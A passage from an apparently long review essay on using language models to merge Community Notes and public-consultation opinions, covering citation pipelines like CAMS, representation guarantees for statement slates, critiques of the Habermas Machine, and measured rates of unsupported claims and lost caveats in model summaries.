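The system keeps adding the highest-scoring cluster until none reaches 0.6. A language model turns the chosen claims into prose and must end every sentence with the labels of the clusters it used. A checking model then tests whether the quotations support each sentence as a whole, and splits the sentence into single facts and tests each one to catch an unsupported clause in an otherwise sound sentence. If a sentence fails, the system tries to repair it up to twice before deleting it.

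This design guarantees that every sentence in the summary carries at least one label and that every label leads to at least one real stretch of source text. Guan calls this the *provenance invariant*. It holds even if all the models perform badly, because the system looks each label up in a stored table. The source text can still fail to support the sentence, and Guan names five ways this can happen. The examples below apply them to the medical-debt notes, but the rates come from Guan's tests on news articles.

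| What goes wrong | Possible example | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|
| The claim misreads its quotation | "SCOTUS ruled on" becomes "SCOTUS blocked" | 10% of claims, or 6% after filtering |
| The rewording fills in a wrong detail | "Do this" becomes "cancel student loans" | 12% of claims |
| The search finds the same words in the wrong place | The link goes to an earlier use of "medical debt" | 4% of quotations |
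| Clustering merges different claims | "Debt" and "medical debt" count as one claim | 3% wrongly merged, 21% wrongly split |
| The checking model makes a mistake | "Has banned" passes as a version of "plans to ban" | Tested only on contradictions: 81% of those flagged were real, and 35% of real ones were missed |

Guan used collections of English news articles to compare CAMS with Slobodkin and colleagues' method and with a model that cites passages as it writes. Three paid annotators judged 255 claims from each system without knowing which system had produced them.

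| | Citing while writing | Passages chosen first | CAMS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims fully supported, according to annotators | 68% | 82% | 89% |
| Average time to check a claim | 31 seconds | 14 seconds | 9 seconds |
| Citation precision, scored automatically | 59% | 76% | 84% |
| Supporting sources found when a claim has several | not reported | 38% | 64% |
| Cost of producing a summary | 1× | 2.5× | 8× |

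CAMS takes 65 seconds longer than the simplest system to produce a summary but saves a reader 22 seconds per claim checked, so it saves time overall once someone checks three claims. Most of the time readers save comes from citing short passages, which the older method also does.

The gain in the fourth row matters most for merging, and it depends on clustering, without which CAMS found only 31 percent of the supporting sources. Guan also tested whether simply citing more sources would achieve the same result. When the second-best document was added to every citation, the system found 57 percent of the supporting sources, but only 55 percent of the sources it cited were correct, compared with 75 percent for CAMS.

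Guan then tested whether it helps to attach the sources before writing. A variant of CAMS used the same claims, clusters and writing model but added the citations afterwards. Its citation precision was 79 percent, against 84 percent for the full system. Of the variant's sentences, 11 percent had no citation, and the rest cited fewer passages than the full system's did. Guan reports this as a negative result: attaching sources first ties each sentence to its source but does not make the summary more accurate.

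Five points matters when the full system leads the older method by only eight, but another of Guan's tests supports the conclusion. Without its final checking stage, CAMS scored 77 percent, close to the older method's 76. Restoring the check raised CAMS to 84 percent with almost no loss of coverage. The same check raised the older method by only one point, while the share of its statements with full citation support fell from 78 to 63 percent. So the improvement came mainly from checking sentences after writing them, and claims seem to make a failed sentence easier to repair.

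### The medical-debt notes in the pipeline

Working through the notes that De and colleagues merged shows what such a system would catch. Leaving aside the predictions about Biden's promise, the first stage might produce four claims:

| Claim | Words in the note | Note |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The president has no authority to cancel debt | "POTUS does not have authority to cancel debt" | Court |
| 2. The Supreme Court ruled on an earlier attempt to cancel student loans | "SCOTUS ruled on previous attempt to cancel student loans" | Court |
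| 3. Biden does not have the power to cancel medical debt | "He does not have the power to do this" | Blunt |
| 4. Biden's administration plans to ban medical debt from credit reports | "plans to ban medical debt from credit reports" | Credit |

The system would not merge claims 1 and 3, although they look like duplicates, because claim 1 entails claim 3 but not the other way round. A sentence about medical debt could cite both. If the model had reworded claim 1 to say "medical debt", the two would have merged, but the rewording would have narrowed what the contributor wrote.

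The model could write that Biden does not have the authority to cancel medical debt (claims 1 and 3) and that his administration plans to ban it from credit reports (claim 4). If it wrote the published Supernote instead, the last check would split the note's first sentence into single facts, including that the Supreme Court's ruling indicates a lack of authority. A strict checker would send the sentence back for repair because of that fact. "Unilaterally" would pass, and "is working to" might pass. The check would not cover "however", since it isn't a fact.

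These links end at the contributors' notes. To reach the NPR article, the system would have to treat it as a source too.

### How much text a citation should cover

Citing short passages saves readers time, but models may be worse at it. In *Are Finer Citations Always Better?*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave four models the same documents divided into blocks of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 sentences. The models answered 585 questions and cited blocks by number. Because larger blocks contain more text, the researchers compared only statements that cited similar amounts in total.

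Citation quality was lowest with blocks of one or two sentences. It usually peaked at four to eight sentences, about a paragraph, then leveled off or declined. For statements citing 8 to 15 sentences, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model scored 0.37 out of 1 with single sentences and 0.67 with blocks of eight. Moving each model from single sentences to its best block size changed the correctness of its answers only slightly, by between −2.3 and +4.4 percent.

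The proposed explanation is that a sentence often cannot support a claim alone. In one example, a sentence names Alberic III, but the relationship the question asks about appears in the surrounding sentences. The model answered correctly but cited only the sentence with the name, which does not support the answer. Citing the whole paragraph would have included both the name and the relationship. Models also tend to find the right part of a document but miss the exact sentences, and a larger block can include the sentences they missed. When blocks get too large, irrelevant text seems to distract the model, and it overlooks evidence.

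Part of the improvement may come from the scoring, which counts a block as relevant if anything in it is relevant. Suppose a model cites eight consecutive sentences, three of which bear on the claim. Their precision is 38 percent if they are cited separately but 100 percent if they are cited as one block, although the reader gets the same text. Wang and colleagues answer that recall, which they judge on all the cited text together, fell at the largest block size in 14 of 16 comparisons. That shows very large blocks do harm, but not how much of the improvement from sentences to paragraphs is real. In the two models they examine most closely, recall also improved up to blocks of eight sentences, so the benefit is probably real but smaller than the combined score suggests.

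They did not measure how long people take to check citations of each size. Guan's timings favor short passages, and Guan argues that a claim reworded to stand alone avoids the problem because it includes its context. The conflict is mild for Community Notes because a whole note is only a few sentences long, so a system can cite all of it without breaking up the contributor's reasoning or giving the reader much to search through. The choice of citation size matters more for the articles the notes cite.

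### When the link is right and the sentence is wrong

Critics object that a working link can lend authority to a sentence its source doesn't support. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, asked 14 models to answer clinical questions from medical guidelines and back every claim with an exact quotation. Claude Opus 5 attached a genuine quotation to 98 percent of its claims, but the quotations fully supported only 37 percent of them. One answer advised starting low-dose aspirin from the twelfth week of pregnancy, with a quotation that gave the dose and the purpose but not the week. A hurried reader might assume the quotation covers the whole sentence.

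In most of these cases the model had left out evidence rather than invented a claim. When Zhang and colleagues searched the guideline sections the model had read, they found full support for 85 percent of its claims, up from 37 percent. Most models also did better when told that their quotations must cover every point. These results are encouraging for attribution, because a missing quotation is easier to fix than a false claim. They also show why a system has to check both that each quotation exists and what it supports.

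The other complaint is that strict linking produces poor synthesis. Gerami and colleagues warn that a model that must cite one source per sentence may avoid conclusions that depend on several. Worledge and colleagues, cited by B and colleagues, studied styles ranging from plain extracts to free AI prose. Freer writing raised perceived usefulness by as much as 200 percent, but cut the share of properly cited sentences by as much as half, and readers took up to three times as long to check a citation.

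A system can avoid the one-source rule by letting a sentence cite several claims, as CAMS does. It can also show readers how each sentence relates to its source. *GenProve* (2026) has the model label each citation as a quotation, a compression or an inference. "As indicated by the Supreme Court's ruling" would be labeled an inference, and a reader with little time could check that phrase first. However, the model assigns these labels itself and may get them wrong.

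Defenders of attribution argue that links make a summary's errors quick to find, and the checking times support this. They can accept that links do not make the summary faithful. Links only help if somebody checks them, and Guan recommends the method for legal, medical and journalistic review, where people read to verify, but not for text that people skim. Most people who see a note on X are skimming, but the contributors who rate it are supposed to be checking, and they have less time for each note than they used to. Links would let them check a merged note against the original notes in seconds.

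Links still lead only to the material the model used. The merged note on medical debt has no link to the blunt note's argument that re-election would change nothing. A system like CAMS could list the claims it left out, but going through that list is already much of the work of reading the notes separately.

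## The case for keeping claims separate

The merged note on medical debt has three contributors but reads as if one person wrote it. This suggests that they agree, though they had not agreed on anything and may hold different views.

Merging also removes people's own words, and those words can help a reader decide how far to trust them. Anyone who reads the blunt note in full can see that its author was impatient and linked to no evidence. The merged note combines that author's claim with the better-sourced claim from the court note in one smooth clause.

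Nobody is accountable for the merged summary, either. If "unilaterally" turns out to be wrong, all three contributors can truthfully say they never wrote it. Linking each sentence to its source would show which words came from whom, but the summary would still read as one person's view.

The alternative need not be a pile of 500 unread consultation responses. Several systems shorten the pile while leaving the claims apart.

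### Voting on one another's statements

On Pol.is, an online consultation platform, participants submit short statements about a policy question and vote on each other's. Software groups people who vote alike, and a report lists statements that capture the main viewpoints, in the words of the people who wrote them. *Generative Social Choice* (Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia, 2025) reports that governments in Taiwan, Australia and elsewhere have used Pol.is for national policymaking.

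Suppose a town asks its residents whether to close the high street to cars. Residents who agree with "Close it to all traffic" mostly disagree with "The shops will lose customers", and vice versa, so their votes form two groups. If both groups agree with "Keep the disabled parking bays", the report can list that as common ground, and nobody has to write a compromise. The software finds the groups from the votes alone, so it cannot distort a sentence by misreading it.

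Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) argue in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* that votes on separate statements may also miss people's reasons. Two residents might both vote to close the street, one for cleaner air and the other to keep out visitors, and their votes would look identical.

### A guarantee for every large enough group

A language model can write several statements instead of one, each for a different part of the group. In *Generative Social Choice* (2023), Fish, Gölz and colleagues call this set a slate and prove that their method doesn't leave out any large enough group with a shared view.

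Checking a slate starts with assigning each participant one of its statements, with the same number of people per statement. With 100 people and 5 statements, each statement covers 20 people. An assignment fails if 20 or more people would all rate the same other statement at or above a certain level, but each rate their assigned statement below that level. The slate has *balanced justified representation* if at least one assignment leaves no such group.

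In the high street consultation, suppose 60 people want the street closed, 20 want it open and 20 want it closed only at weekends. Each person likes statements of their own view and dislikes the rest. A slate with three statements for closing, one for opening and one for weekend closing passes. A slate with four for closing and one for opening fails, because the 20 weekend supporters all receive statements they dislike and would all like "Close it at weekends".

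The method builds the slate one statement at a time. The model looks for the statement whose 20th-highest rating, among people who don't yet have a statement, is as high as possible. The method assigns that statement to the 20 people who rate it highest, then repeats the search with the other 80 and continues until everyone has a statement, which takes five rounds in total.

The method cannot ignore an entire group of 20 people who share a view. Until the first of them left the pool, all 20 were waiting, so the model could have written the statement they all wanted. The top 20 supporters of the statement it did write must therefore have rated it at least as highly. The person who left was one of those supporters, so at least one member of the group got a statement they rated that highly.

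However, a group counts as ignored only if *every* member gets a worse statement. It follows that up to 19 people who share a view can be left with a statement they rate lower:

| People who share a view | Minimum number who get a statement they rate as highly |
|---|---|
| 19 | 0 |
| 20 | 1 |
| 40 | 21 |
| 60 | 41 |

The guarantee is therefore strong for large groups and weak for those just above the threshold. It also requires the model to always find the best statement and correctly predict how each person would rate it. Boehmer and colleagues prove a looser version that weakens gradually as the model makes more mistakes.

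In a trial on abortion policy, Fish and colleagues collected opinions from 100 US residents and produced five statements. They then surveyed a new sample of 100 people and assigned each statement to 20 of them. Eighty-four said their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", and only one felt less than "well" represented. That is a good result on such a divisive subject, especially since the model had never read these people's opinions. But the model wrote all five statements, so although the method avoids merging everyone's views into a single voice, it doesn't preserve anyone's own words.

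A slate can still make a lone opinion look as common as a majority one if both get equal space. To prevent this, Boehmer and colleagues limit the slate's total length, for example to 100 words, and require each opinion's share of the space to reflect its share of the people. If nine people hold one opinion and one holds the opposite, the majority opinion gets nine-tenths of the words.

### Choosing among statements people wrote

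An algorithm can preserve people's wording by selecting from the opinions they submitted. *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (Hafid, Berriche and Cointet, 2026) compares several ways of doing this. It leaves out AI-written summaries, partly because earlier research found that they underrepresent minority views.

Hafid and colleagues took their main data from Remesh, a platform similar to Pol.is, where Americans had answered six questions about protest. Between 105 and 307 people answered each question and voted on a few of the other answers, and a model estimated the missing votes. The researchers counted a person as unrepresented if they approved of none of the selected opinions. They focused on the two questions where five randomly chosen opinions left more than 20 percent of people unrepresented.

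| Method | What it selects | Results on the two controversial questions |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement | The opinions with the most approvals | Represented people no better than random choice, and sometimes worse |
| Bridging | Opinions with the highest approval in whichever political group likes them least | Better than engagement, but usually behind the methods based on representation |
| Diversity | Opinions that leave no other opinion far from a selected one | Covered the widest range of views, but with no guarantee for large groups |
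| Balanced representation | Opinions that each stand for an equal share of people | Large early gains in representation |
| Balanced representation without near-duplicates | The same, but avoiding opinions with similar voters | Usually the largest gains with two or three opinions |

Popularity does so badly because it can leave a large minority unrepresented. In the high street example, the five most popular opinions could all come from the 60 people who want the street closed, and none from the other 40. Community Notes is also based on bridging, but X infers people's viewpoints from their ratings, whereas this version needs to know their politics.

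No method came first on every measure, and the test covered only two controversial questions. The results largely held up on a second dataset with complete votes, from the UK citizens' assembly that tested the Habermas Machine, but each group there had only five people and five opinions. When the algorithms could select only one opinion, selecting by popularity alone left the fewest people unrepresented. Hafid and colleagues did not ask participants whether the selected opinions represented them, since they worked entirely from stored votes.

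### What critics object to in a single group statement

Political theorists have objected to the Habermas Machine, which drafts one statement for a group and revises it after criticism. Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, argues that its design puts too much weight on agreement and reduces people to writing and rating opinions. Deliberation between people can be worthwhile even if they discover that their positions are irreconcilable, whereas the machine has failed if it produces no agreement.

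Palomo Hernández also objects that participants never argue with one another. They write twice and evaluate twice, always in private, so nobody has to defend a reason to someone who rejects it. If their opinions converge, they cannot have persuaded one another directly, because they communicate only through the machine. He calls such a participant a "political patient" rather than a political agent. His analysis relies on what DeepMind has published, because the system was not publicly available.

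The name sharpened the dispute. The builders took it from the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who, they said, expected agreement to emerge when rational people deliberate under ideal conditions. Palomo Hernández replies that Habermas asks people to be open to agreement when they argue but does not require them to reach it, and that Habermas regards any outcome as open to challenge. The blog post *Habermas distances himself from Google's "Habermas Machine"* (2025) reports that Habermas himself complained in the newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung that the researchers had misunderstood his theory. DeepMind responded that it did not intend to use his name in future.

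*Letter in Science (2025)*, from the research group MINT, summarizes a May 2025 letter to *Science* in which the philosophers Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg question what participants' approval means. They suggest that participants may have trusted the system because it seemed objective, even though its builders had chosen how to rank statements and tune the model. If so, some of the approval was for the system's supposed neutrality, not for the text. Cohen and Kugelberg call for research into how much such perceptions affect the outcome.

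Henrik Skaug Sætra, who studies the ethics of technology, writes in Communications of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation* that people may examine a statement less critically if they think a machine is neutral, and may be less inclined to blame a machine than a person. He also objects that the researchers measured agreement but not whether participants came to respect or trust one another. Without those measures, he argues, we can't tell whether the group resolved anything or merely found wording that created an "illusion of consensus".

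These critics are mostly defending a kind of conversation that separate statements don't provide either. People who vote on Pol.is or fill in a survey for Fish and colleagues don't argue face to face. The critics' objections to required agreement and apparent neutrality apply more directly to merged summaries. A council that reads "residents want a balanced approach to traffic" may not realize that the shopkeepers and the cyclists both rejected that approach.

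### The builders' replies

Tessler and colleagues answer that the machine's statements are proposals, which participants can criticize, revise or reject. They add that a group statement doesn't have to hide disagreement. It could report where the group agrees and disagrees, and so set the agenda for a vote or a negotiation. The original study (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) also found that successful statements incorporated dissenting views while respecting the majority position.

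The builders also defend private participation. People who don't meet face less pressure to give acceptable answers, and they may be more honest if nobody can trace an opinion to them. In surveys after the experiments, participants felt most of the time that they had affected the outcome and almost never felt unwanted pressure to adopt a view. But the builders concede that people who never meet have little chance to develop trust or empathy, and that it is unclear how much this affects whether participants accept the result in the long run.

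The right to reject a statement works well in a group of five, whose members can all read the text and object. It helps less with a statement drawn from 1,000 opinions. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that seeking approval from so many people might produce short, bland statements, and that it is already hard to check whether such a statement includes invented opinions. They propose splitting the 1,000 people into 100 tables of ten, merging the opinions at each table, then merging the tables' statements in clusters of ten, and then merging the ten clusters' statements. Participants could inspect the text at every level, but their opinions would go through three rounds of rewriting to produce the final statement.

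*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (Zaghouani, 2026) proposes a compromise in which each group statement would have to include at least one minority criticism and a line listing the remaining conflicts. Software would link every clause to the contributions behind it, and test the links by removing a contribution and having the model write the clause again. Participants could normally challenge up to three clauses per round as misrepresenting them. This would at least partly address all three complaints, but the design still needs testing.

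### The cost of more text

A slate of separate statements can show a council where residents stand, but the council still has to make a decision. In *HABERMOLT*, Low, Duys and colleagues (2026) found a tension between representing everyone and giving a policymaker something to draft from, even within single statements. They compared ten ways of producing one statement from the opinions of AI agents that deliberate on behalf of users. Language models judged the results, and no method was best at both aims. A council may reasonably want the separate statements as evidence and a merged text as a draft.

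Every additional statement also takes effort to read, and a note under a post on X has little room. Five statements in a 280-character note would have 56 characters each. The court note's opening words, "POTUS does not have authority to cancel debt", already take up 44, before any reason or caveat. If X shows only one statement, the representation guarantee covers almost nothing, because with 100 people it protects only a view that all 100 share.

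Community Notes already keeps human-written notes separate, and the result is the shortage of displayed notes that led De and colleagues to try merging.

Proportional representation is also the wrong aim for a factual correction. If 20 of 100 contributors believe that a president can cancel medical debt by decree, a representative slate of five has to include their view, whether or not it is true. That would be a fair record of opinion in a consultation, but a note under a misleading post could end up repeating the error it is meant to correct.

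## How often a merged summary says what no source said

The earlier example of a pipeline choosing among 100 candidate notes, 10 of them with an unsupported claim, used made-up numbers, and the real rate matters a good deal. Filters and raters can probably handle the problem if models add an unsupported claim to one note in a thousand. At one in four, a pipeline that keeps the most appealing candidate has many bad ones to pick from.

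### Four ways to add a claim

Models seldom need to make something up from nothing to say what no source said. The fictional notes below are about a bridge, and each merged sentence goes beyond them in a different way.

| What the model does | Note A | Note B | Merged sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuses sentences about different things | The bridge carries 40,000 cars a day. | The city will close one lane until June. | The city will keep 40,000 cars a day off the bridge until June. |
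| Inserts a link | The city cut its repair budget in 2023. | Engineers closed the bridge in 2024. | Budget cuts forced engineers to close the bridge in 2024. |
| Blends two people | Ana Ruiz inspected the bridge. | The state fined Ana Reyes for filing false reports. | The state has fined the bridge's inspector for filing false reports. |
| Fills in a requested topic (injuries) | The bridge closed at noon. | Police sent traffic through the town. | The closure caused no injuries. |

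In the first three rows, most of the merged sentence comes from one note or the other, so someone who glances back at the notes will recognize the material and may miss the mistake. The claim about injuries has no basis in either note, but it sounds so ordinary that few readers would think to check it.

Sentence fusion was already a problem before large language models. In *Analyzing Sentence Fusion in Abstractive Summarization*, Lebanoff, Muchovej and colleagues (2019) examined summaries of 100 news articles, looking at sentences that combined two sentences from the same article. People judged 61.7 percent of these fused sentences faithful on average across five summarization systems, compared with 88.4 percent in human-written summaries. The three systems that fused most often had the lowest rates, so pooling all the systems' fused sentences lowers the share to about 57 percent.

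Faithfulness depended heavily on how a system joined the sentences. When it put two stretches of similar length end to end, 83 percent of the results were faithful. That fell to 53 percent when it replaced a name or description in one sentence with one from the other, and to 25 percent for anything more elaborate. Today's models write far better than these systems did, so the percentages are out of date. But the task was easier than merging notes, because both sentences came from one article.

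Later models also insert links that the source lacks. In *FABLES*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2024) had models summarize new novels, mostly by summarizing each section and merging the results. People who had read the books checked the summaries' claims. Of the 205 unfaithful claims they analyzed, 11.2 percent got a cause or an effect wrong. In one summary, a man became a suspect because the murders were meticulous, when the novel's reason was that he had abused his former girlfriend.

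According to *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026), the remaining errors in STORM, an early system that researched a topic and wrote a cited report, came mainly from unsupported connections and inaccurate paraphrase, not from made-up sources. ChatGPT made a similar mistake in *Not Wrong, But Untrue* (Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos, 2025) when asked about documents on the proposed US ban of TikTok. It presented the ban as a response to Chinese policy, an idea that was not in the document it cited.

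The best evidence on blending comes from agents, models that look through several items, choose one and report on it. In *Phantom Merge*, Zhu, Guo and Dong (2026) counted claims about the chosen item that were not supported by what the model had seen of it. The count includes facts taken from another item, features the user had asked for, and statements that contradict the item's description. In tests of four open-weight models on four kinds of task, between 0.4 and 54.1 percent of runs contained at least one such claim.

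Qwen3-32B had the highest rate, on telecom support, where every faulty claim borrowed a fact from another item. On shopping tasks, most faulty claims credited the product with a feature the customer wanted, which is closer to the injuries example. These rates don't carry over to merged notes, because the researchers deliberately included many shopping runs with the error and because choosing a product is a different task from summarizing. They do show that one model can routinely make a mistake that another rarely makes.

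### What "up to 75 percent" counts

*From Single to Multi* (Belem, Maekawa and colleagues, 2024) is the most detailed study of what goes wrong when models summarize several documents. It tested models that are now old: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.

Belem and colleagues used documents that earlier researchers had generated from lists of separate points, called insights, so they knew what a correct summary should contain. Half of the documents are news articles, and half are conversations such as medical appointments and debates. The documents average about 750 words, the same insight appears in several of them, and none contradicts another. The researchers grouped them in sets of 2, 3, 4, 5 or 10, with 500 sets of each size for each kind of document. They then asked the models for a bulleted summary of what each set said about one subtopic.

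GPT-4o-mini compared the bullets with the insights, which gave two measures:

recall = relevant insights that the summary covers / all relevant insights in the documents

false discovery rate = bullets that match no relevant insight / all bullets

Suppose the documents contain six relevant insights and a model writes eight bullets. Five of the bullets each match a different insight. Recall is then 5/6 (83 percent), and the false discovery rate is 3/8 (38 percent).

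The models' average false discovery rates ran from about 20 to 45 percent on news and from 52 to 75 percent on conversations. Going from two documents to ten changed the rate by no more than about five percentage points for most models, although Gemini's rose by up to ten. Recall fell much more, because the summaries did not grow in proportion to the number of insights to cover.

In another test, the models had to report only insights that appeared in more than one document. A fact-checker might want this, since a point that several people make independently looks more reliable. The summaries got shorter, but the false discovery rate rose by an average of 10.5 points on news and 4.2 points on conversations.

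Errors were also more common late in a summary. The first three bullets did not follow this pattern, because models often opened with a remark too general to match any insight. After the third bullet, accuracy declined down the list, and GPT-4o and Gemini tended to end with one or two "takeaways". Cutting every list after five bullets helped more than filters meant to detect bad bullets, but it raised a combined score for recall and precision by at most 2.5 points.

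The researchers asked the models about a subtopic that fitted the theme but that none of the documents discussed, and told them to answer "No insights found" in such cases. GPT-3.5 wrote a summary anyway up to 79 percent of the time, and GPT-4o up to 44 percent. Llama 3.1 did best, but still wrote one in about 29 percent of cases. Adding documents made the models more likely to write a summary. In a consultation, a council that asks a model for residents' views on parking may therefore get a summary of such views even if no resident mentioned parking.

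The false discovery rate counts every bullet that fails to match a relevant insight, including true ones, so the 75 percent figure does not mean that three-quarters of the text was fabricated. The researchers read more than 700 bullets themselves and sorted the errors into four kinds. The shares below are ranges across the five models for summaries of two news articles, and they overlap because one bullet can have several errors. The examples are invented.

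| Kind of error | Example | Share of errors |
|---|---|---|
| Too general, or needlessly detailed | "The bridge closure raises several issues" | 52–79% |
| Off the subtopic or repetitive | A bullet about the repair budget in a summary about traffic | 23–87% |
| Distorts the documents | "Residents oppose the closure", when one resident did | 11–36% |
| Fabricated | "The closure caused no injuries" | 0–9% |

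Only the last two kinds, distorted and fabricated bullets, are unfaithful in the sense used here. Their largest share of the errors was 40 percent, for Qwen 2. Multiplying that by the highest false discovery rate on news, 45 percent, gives a rough ceiling of 18 percent of bullets that misstate the articles. In the test of shared insights, more than half of the errors were points that only one article made, which broke the instruction but could still be faithful.

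The 75 percent figure comes from conversations, where the result also shifts by about 30 percent depending on whether a partial match counts as correct. The measure can even count good merging as an error. When the judge wrongly marked a bullet as an error, it was usually because the model had combined two broad ideas in it.

### Measurements of current models

Few researchers have tested recent models on several documents at once, and no published test seems to cover notes of a sentence or two. In the closest test, *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026) had five models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, summarize 245 sets of news articles, each set about one event. They told the models not to add outside information. Four automatic checkers then split every summary into claims and looked for support in the articles.

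The models averaged between 74 and 76 percent, so about a quarter of their claims failed the check. The true share of unsupported claims is probably lower, because some of the failures are presumably the checkers' own mistakes. Human-written summaries of the same articles scored 82 percent, and checker mistakes presumably lowered that score too, so the gap of five to eight points between people and models is firmer evidence than either score.

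Guan reports a similar level on a different collection of news stories. A model with a plain prompt to summarize and cite scored 75 percent on FActScore, one of the same four checkers. Guan's claim-based pipeline used the same model and scored 90 percent, or 85 percent without its final check. How a system uses a model can evidently matter more than which leading model it uses, since the leading models in Liu and colleagues' test scored within three points of each other.

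Hagar and colleagues instead counted how many answers contained at least one unsupported statement. They had ChatGPT with GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Google's NotebookLM answer questions using 10 to 300 documents about TikTok. Of the 40 answers, 12 contained such a statement. The rate was 40 percent for both ChatGPT and Gemini but 13 percent for NotebookLM, which cites its sources. The tools mostly got names and numbers right. More often, they erred by adding confident remarks about a document's purpose or audience, or by stating someone's opinion as fact. One person marked all the answers, and each tool gave 15 at most, so the percentages are rough.

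In *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026) ran a harsher test on six agents that search the web and write reports. They found that between 10 and 15 percent of the agents' claims had no support in anything the agent had retrieved. However, they had chosen 75 of their 100 questions because other agents made many errors on them, and had deliberately made the other 25 unanswerable. Their checker was also wrong about 5 percent of claims on one standard test and 13 percent on another, error rates comparable to the share of the agents' claims it marked as unsupported.

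With long legal records, omissions are the bigger problem. *GAVEL* (Dou, Mamut and Xu, 2026) compared 12 models' summaries of 100 civil rights lawsuits with summaries by legal experts. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, covered only 55 percent of the checklist details in the expert's summary, while 67 percent of the details it gave matched the expert's. A correct detail counted against the model if the expert had left it out, so the unmatched third is not all error.

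### Is summarization nearly solved?

Pu, Gao and Wan argued in *Summarization is (Almost) Dead* (2023) that most conventional research on summarization was no longer necessary. Their annotators preferred summaries by GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to human-written ones on all five tasks. In summaries of 50 sets of news articles, the annotators found hallucinations in 5 sentences written by GPT-4 and 62 written by people. Of the human errors, 73 percent added information that was not in the articles, rather than contradicting them.

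Liu and colleagues' results suggest the opposite. Across five datasets, annotators ranked the human summary above a given model's summary between 66 and 90 percent of the time. They rated the human summaries as more informative and more faithful, though GPT's and Claude's read more smoothly. For summaries of multiple news articles, the human ones scored 0.32 points higher on faithfulness on a five-point scale. The gap grew to 0.38 when crowd workers wrote new summaries that no model could have seen in training. Asking the models to list the main claims first, or to correct their own drafts, barely narrowed the gap.

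Liu and colleagues offer three reasons why earlier studies may have favored the models. Some studies used models as judges, which may prefer their own writing or be swayed by the order in which they see the summaries. That doesn't apply to Pu and colleagues, who used human annotators. The third reason is that asking only about overall quality rewards fluent writing. This can't be the whole explanation, because Liu and colleagues' own annotators also ranked the summaries overall and still put the human ones first. But those annotators also had to score faithfulness and informativeness separately, which may have made them give more weight to content.

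Finally, they point out that people add true background, which a check against the source alone counts as an error. One of their datasets supports this: human-written news stories about scientific papers scored below those by all five models when the checkers had only the papers, but the human scores recovered once the checkers could also search the web. A merged summary can be true and still unfaithful, though, so checking against the sources alone is the right test here. People beat the models on that test for multi-article news.

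The 62 human errors in 2023 are weak evidence of how well people can keep to their sources, because Pu and colleagues took their human summaries from the web, where the writers presumably felt free to add what they knew. It is harder to explain why human annotators found only five errors by GPT-4 in 2023, when software rejected a quarter of the claims made by much better models in 2026. Much of the difference must come from how errors were counted, since the annotators looked for bad sentences and the software tested every small claim.

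Current models still make plain mistakes. Liu and colleagues had the five models write abstracts of their paper and found eight errors, including two reversed findings. These errors are enough to show that summarization isn't solved, but they don't give an error rate for merged notes.

### A measurement for short notes

Three Community Notes are much easier to read than ten news articles, so a model should make fewer mistakes with them. But the contributors may disagree, and the 280-character limit encourages the model to fuse sentences.

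The nearest evidence comes from *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025), which split model-written biographies into short claims and had a small model, Llama 3 8B, merge claims back into text. If both steps had worked perfectly, the result would have been entirely factual. The paper reports 92.7 and 94.4 percent factuality for two sets of biographies. Merging caused 5 of 20 sampled errors. If that proportion holds, merging introduced errors into between one and two claims in a hundred. This is encouraging for such a small model, but 20 errors is a tiny sample, and the claims did not come from several people who disagreed.

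A proper test would take posts with at least two human-written notes and have current models merge each post's notes within X's limit. People should merge the same notes under the same limit, to show how many additions come from the task itself. The models should also rewrite single notes, to show how many more additions they make when merging several.

Annotators would split each merged note into claims and check every claim against all of its source notes together. Comparing the note with an ideal summary would repeat the problem in Belem and colleagues' measure, which counts a true but unexpected point as an error. Asking a model for one overall score is no better. In *Preserving What Matters*, Fahimi, Pottanigari and colleagues (2026) had models compress several related documents into 100 words. A model acting as judge took about five points off the summaries' hallucination scores on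 a ten-point scale because it treated omitted details as if they were unsupported, even though the summaries had not become less truthful.

Annotators would need to judge each claim by both a strict and a lenient standard. The difference between the two totals would show how much the rate of unsupported claims depends on how strict the checker is. Annotators could also record whether the model fused sentences, added a link between claims, blended two people's views or filled in a topic, since each error needs a different fix.

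The test need not be very large. If about 5 percent of claims were unsupported, roughly 1,800 claims (600 notes with three claims each) would be enough to estimate the rate to within one percentage point. But errors tend to cluster, so a thousand notes would be safer. In Hagar and colleagues' test, Gemini's faulty answers averaged four unsupported statements each. The notes are short enough for several people to check each one.

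For each post, the annotators should check both the note that a Supernotes-style pipeline selects and one drawn at random from the same 100 candidates. If the selected notes contained more unsupported claims than the random ones, choosing by predicted approval would be making merged notes less faithful.

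## Whether caveats survive

A model can also make an unsupported claim by leaving words out. For example, a contributor might write that a chemical leak *may* have come from a factory, and the model might drop the "may" in its summary. This error is harder to spot than an invented fact because the topic, the names and the link between the leak and the factory all match the source.

Caveats limit a claim in at least four ways, and a summary can lose any of them:

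| What the caveat limits | Source | Summary |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty | The leak may have come from the factory. | The leak came from the factory. |
| Scope | Most of the 40 nurses we asked work overtime. | Nurses work overtime. |
| Condition | If untreated, the infection causes blindness. | The infection causes blindness. |
| Time | In 2021 the lake was too polluted for swimming. | The lake is too polluted for swimming. |

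A fair count of lost caveats covers only claims that stayed in, because leaving out a whole claim is a different fault.

### Why merging puts caveats at risk

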